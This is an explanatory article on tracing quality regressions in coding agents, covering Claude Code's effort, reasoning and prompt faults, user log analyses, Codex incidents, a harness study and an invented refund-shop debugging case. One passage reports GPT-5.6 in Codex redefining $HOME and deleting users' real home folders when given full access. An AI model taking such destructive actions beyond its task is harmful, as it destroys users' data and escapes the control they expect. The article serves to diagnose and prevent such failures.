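The two effort lines differ because Anthropic's sources give different dates. The April report says high effort returned on April 7, but the changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists that day's change only for Team and Enterprise plans and for customers using an API key or a cloud provider. Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 got high effort back on April 22, although Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues by April 20.

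### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but the complaints didn't point to one cause. In late March, a user who kept returning to old sessions could be affected by both medium effort and lost reasoning, while a colleague who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions was affected by neither. Together, the reports looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

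The company's own staff had trouble noticing the problem, partly because many used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queues also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

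The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. A test suite that starts every task in a new session can't reveal a bug that appears only after an hour's pause. Long-idle sessions are normal for some heavy users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open at once and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones.

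The word limits had gone through several weeks of internal testing without a regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether it means percentage points. A loss of that size is easy to miss, since the refund shop would need about 610 paired tasks to detect a three-point drop.

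### Whether pinning would have helped

Pinning the model would not have prevented any of these faults, because the same weights were receiving different settings and text. Pinning the harness would have helped more, depending on the date of the pin:

| Fault | Pinned model | Pinned harness | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | No help | Probably, if the old version kept its own default | Setting the effort level explicitly |
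| Lost reasoning | No help | Probably, with a version from before March 26 | Starting a new session after a long pause |
| Word limits | No help | Probably, with a version from before April 16 | Comparing the full prompt after each update |

A user who pinned the harness on March 30 would have kept the reasoning bug after Anthropic fixed it on April 10. According to Anthropic, the release that fixed the bug also closed a security hole that could have let an attacker inject commands, so a user pinned to an older version could have remained exposed to it.

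A pinned harness can still change, which is why the table includes the word "probably". Claude Code fetches feature flags, which are settings that Anthropic can change from its servers without a new release. Anthropic doesn't say whether flags contributed to the three faults. Since November 6, 2026, users have been able to set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, which makes every flag use its built-in default. Another setting, `DISABLE_UPDATES`, has blocked even manual updates since April 23.

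Harness updates can also override a user's choice of model. On November 9, Claude Code began moving users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to the alias `fable`, which by then pointed to Fable 5.2. The changelog explains how to switch back, but an operator who didn't read it could think the agent was still using Fable 5.1.

### What users measured

The most detailed outside evidence came from a user with unusually large logs. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, had Claude analyze 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The agent had become much quicker to change files without reading them:

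| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Most of this decline came too early for Anthropic's three faults to explain it. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the change in effort. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed instead to adaptive thinking, which Opus 4.6 had used since February 9 and which lets the model decide how long to reason. benvanik replied that the problem persisted with adaptive thinking off and effort at the maximum, and accused Anthropic of secretly rationing reasoning on subscription plans. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

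The logs can't settle the dispute because the user's work changed at the same time. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project, but by early March was running five to ten or more across ten projects. Another measure came from a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point", which fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But benvanik had added each phrase in response to a failure, so the script was bound to find more in the period it was written for. Running a few dozen saved tasks every week would have distinguished a change in the agent from a change in the work.

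InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that the symptoms in the analysis, which it credits to Stella Laurenzo, closely match the three causes Anthropic identified. They do, but the dates match only partly.

### Criticism and promised remedies

InfoQ also collected objections to Anthropic's account. One commenter suspected that the company dropped old reasoning to save itself money and used latency as an excuse. Anthropic had mentioned cost, but only the cost to users. Cherny explained that one message in a resumed session with 900,000 tokens could use up a significant part of a user's limit. Both motives are plausible, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

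Users had better grounds for complaining about the lack of notice. Anthropic announced the effort change in a dialog inside Claude Code and in the changelog, but one Hacker News user noticed it only when the output got much worse, and lost about a day's work. The changelog for April 16 doesn't mention the word limits, so that change was silent. Operators can now check for such instructions in a public collection of Claude Code's system prompts, which the software company Piebald (2026) updates within minutes of each release.

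A Reddit user reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had reverted the change. That doesn't contradict Anthropic, which had promised to remove only one addition. The user wrote a script to counter five bad habits and found that the output improved. Because the script targeted all five at once, the result doesn't show which change mattered, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis.

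Others complained that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and shows this only in its detailed logs. A person using Claude Code directly may notice a poor result and correct it, but an automated pipeline may pass it on.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version. It also promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence would get longer trials and gradual rollouts. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions and reset all subscribers' usage limits.

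These measures address the faults fairly well, but Anthropic didn't promise to announce every prompt change. The improvement to automated code review is promising, but only one case supports it. When Anthropic gave its review tool the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

Anthropic is still changing how the harness handles old reasoning. On November 4, it removed an earlier fix that had preserved this reasoning in some resumed conversations, and warned in the changelog that the harness might now drop it. An operator whose agent waits hours for customers to reply should test resumed conversations after each update.

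### Later incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI has reported problems with Codex since May 2026, though in much less detail. On July 16, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on the best-explained problem, a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most occurred when users gave Codex full access to their computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, which holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

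The fault was in the model, but it did serious damage only under certain harness settings. A test in a sandbox might have passed, because the sandbox would have protected the real folder. Sottiaux didn't say when the behavior began, so it's unclear whether an update introduced it.

Two other cases have even less documentation. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did worse work in Codex for two days in mid-May. Sottiaux blamed two bugs and announced a fix on May 16, but the article doesn't describe the bugs. In July, Vaughan (2026) described a Codex release that reversed a change to its automatic reviewer's prompt. The change had passed all automated checks but still made the agent worse.

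An investigation may also find no main cause. After similar complaints in 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that OpenAI had found no single large issue to explain a steady decline. The team blamed several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behavior, some of which came from new features such as one that shortens long conversations.

### Holding the model fixed

To find out what the harness contributes, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran one model on their own server and tested it with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. They tested each release twice on the same 50 software bugs. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had one of the best results.

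Chance probably explains a large part of these differences, although Ben Sghaier and colleagues rule it out and attribute them to the harness. The two runs of a release gave different results on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's score. With that error, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed.

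The effect on token use is much clearer. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. The researchers traced the increase to two code changes, which rewrote the search tools and reorganized how tool results reached the model. Both had passed the project's automated checks. Only a test that reversed each change separately could show how much each contributed.

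Token counts are useful because an operator can see them before anyone has judged the result. In this study, failed tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones. A sudden rise may therefore mean that the agent is getting stuck, but it may also mean only that the prompt has grown.

If the shop keeps every old release of its harness, it can use binary search to find the faulty one. It tests the middle release, then the middle of whichever half must contain the fault, and so on. With 40 releases, this takes at most six tests. The search is reliable only if one release introduced the fault and all later releases kept it. In Claude Code, the faults overlapped and ended on different dates, so a search based on overall success could have led to the wrong release.

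### What to record with each run

The shop can restore an earlier setup only if it knows what that setup was. For each refund, the harness should save:

- the model name it requested and the name in the response, including for any subagents
- the harness version, effort level, feature flags and other settings
- hashes of the full prompt, skill and tool definitions, with a copy of each distinct text
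- every tool call and result
- the number of tokens, the longest pause in the conversation and the outcome

Sorting failures by the pause would have pointed to Claude Code's reasoning bug. A fault that affects a tenth of requests may barely move the average, so it also helps to group failures by the customer's plan, the region and the type of order.

Claude Code can produce part of this record. Since April 2026, it has let users log complete requests and responses with `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` and has included the effort level in its usage logs. The shop should remove personal details from the logs and keep them long enough to have some from before the fault. benvanik had lost most of January's logs, which held much of the evidence about how the agent used to work.

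### Narrowing down the cause

The engineer should first replay the same saved tasks on the last good setup and on the current one, and compare both with the old setup's original results:

| Old setup today | New setup today | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| As good as before | Worse | The parts that the shop updated |
| Worse | Worse | The endpoint, the code behind the tools, or their data |
| As good as before | As good as before | Harder requests, or a condition missing from the replay, such as a long pause |

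If the fault is in a part that the shop updated, the engineer starts with the new setup and restores the old version of one part at a time. With four updated parts, this requires testing four setups, compared with 16 for every combination.

Restoring one part at a time can miss two faults that each cause the same failure. If medium effort and a bad prompt line both make the agent skip `get_order`, fixing either one leaves the other in place, so the agent still skips the call and neither fault seems to matter. The engineer can find both by starting from the old setup and adding one new part at a time.

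Two changes may cause a fault only in combination, as Anthropic suggests happened with the word limits and the other prompt changes. If adding single parts to the old setup doesn't reproduce the fault, the engineer has to test pairs. Lines in a prompt can interact in the same way. Removing each line from the current prompt is a better test than adding it to an old one, because it keeps the surrounding text, which may be part of the problem.

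### An invented case at the refund shop

Suppose that the agent's success rate falls by seven points in the last week of November. This log is invented:

| | Week of November 16 | Week of November 23 |
|---|---|---|
| All refunds handled correctly | 91% | 84% |
| Orders with one item | 94% | 91% |
| Orders with several items | 70% | 68% |
| Share of orders with several items | 12% | 30% |
| Model name returned | Same | Same |
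| Harness version | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Effort sent | High | Medium |
| Prompt hash | a41f | c07b |
| Refund skill | 2.3.0 | 2.4.0 |
| Tool definition hash | 9be2 | 9be2 |

The requests have become harder, because customers are returning more orders with several items. If the agent had kept its old success rate for each kind of order, the new mix would have produced

0.70 × 94% + 0.30 × 70% = 86.8%

The harder orders therefore explain about four of the seven points. The other three could be chance or a fault. The log shows three possible causes of a fault. The harness update lowered the default effort and added a line to the prompt, and the refund skill has a new version.

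The engineer runs 200 saved tasks five times on each setup, which costs about $50 per setup at 5 cents a refund. These results are invented too:

| Setup | Passes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything old | 920 |
| Everything new | 880 |
| New, with effort set back to high | 911 |
| New, without the added prompt line | 889 |
| New, with the old skill | 883 |

Two sets of runs on the same setup would typically differ by about ten passes. Restoring high effort gains 31 passes, which is hard to explain by chance. Removing the prompt line gains nine, which could be noise or a small real effect, so that comparison needs more runs. There is no sign that the skill matters.

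The shop now sets the effort to high in its own configuration, so the next change to the default won't affect the agent. It checks the fix on the tasks it had set aside, then switches the test copy back to medium. If the failures return, the engineer can be fairly confident of the cause. The agent already got 30% of orders with several items wrong before the update, so the shop will have to solve that problem separately.
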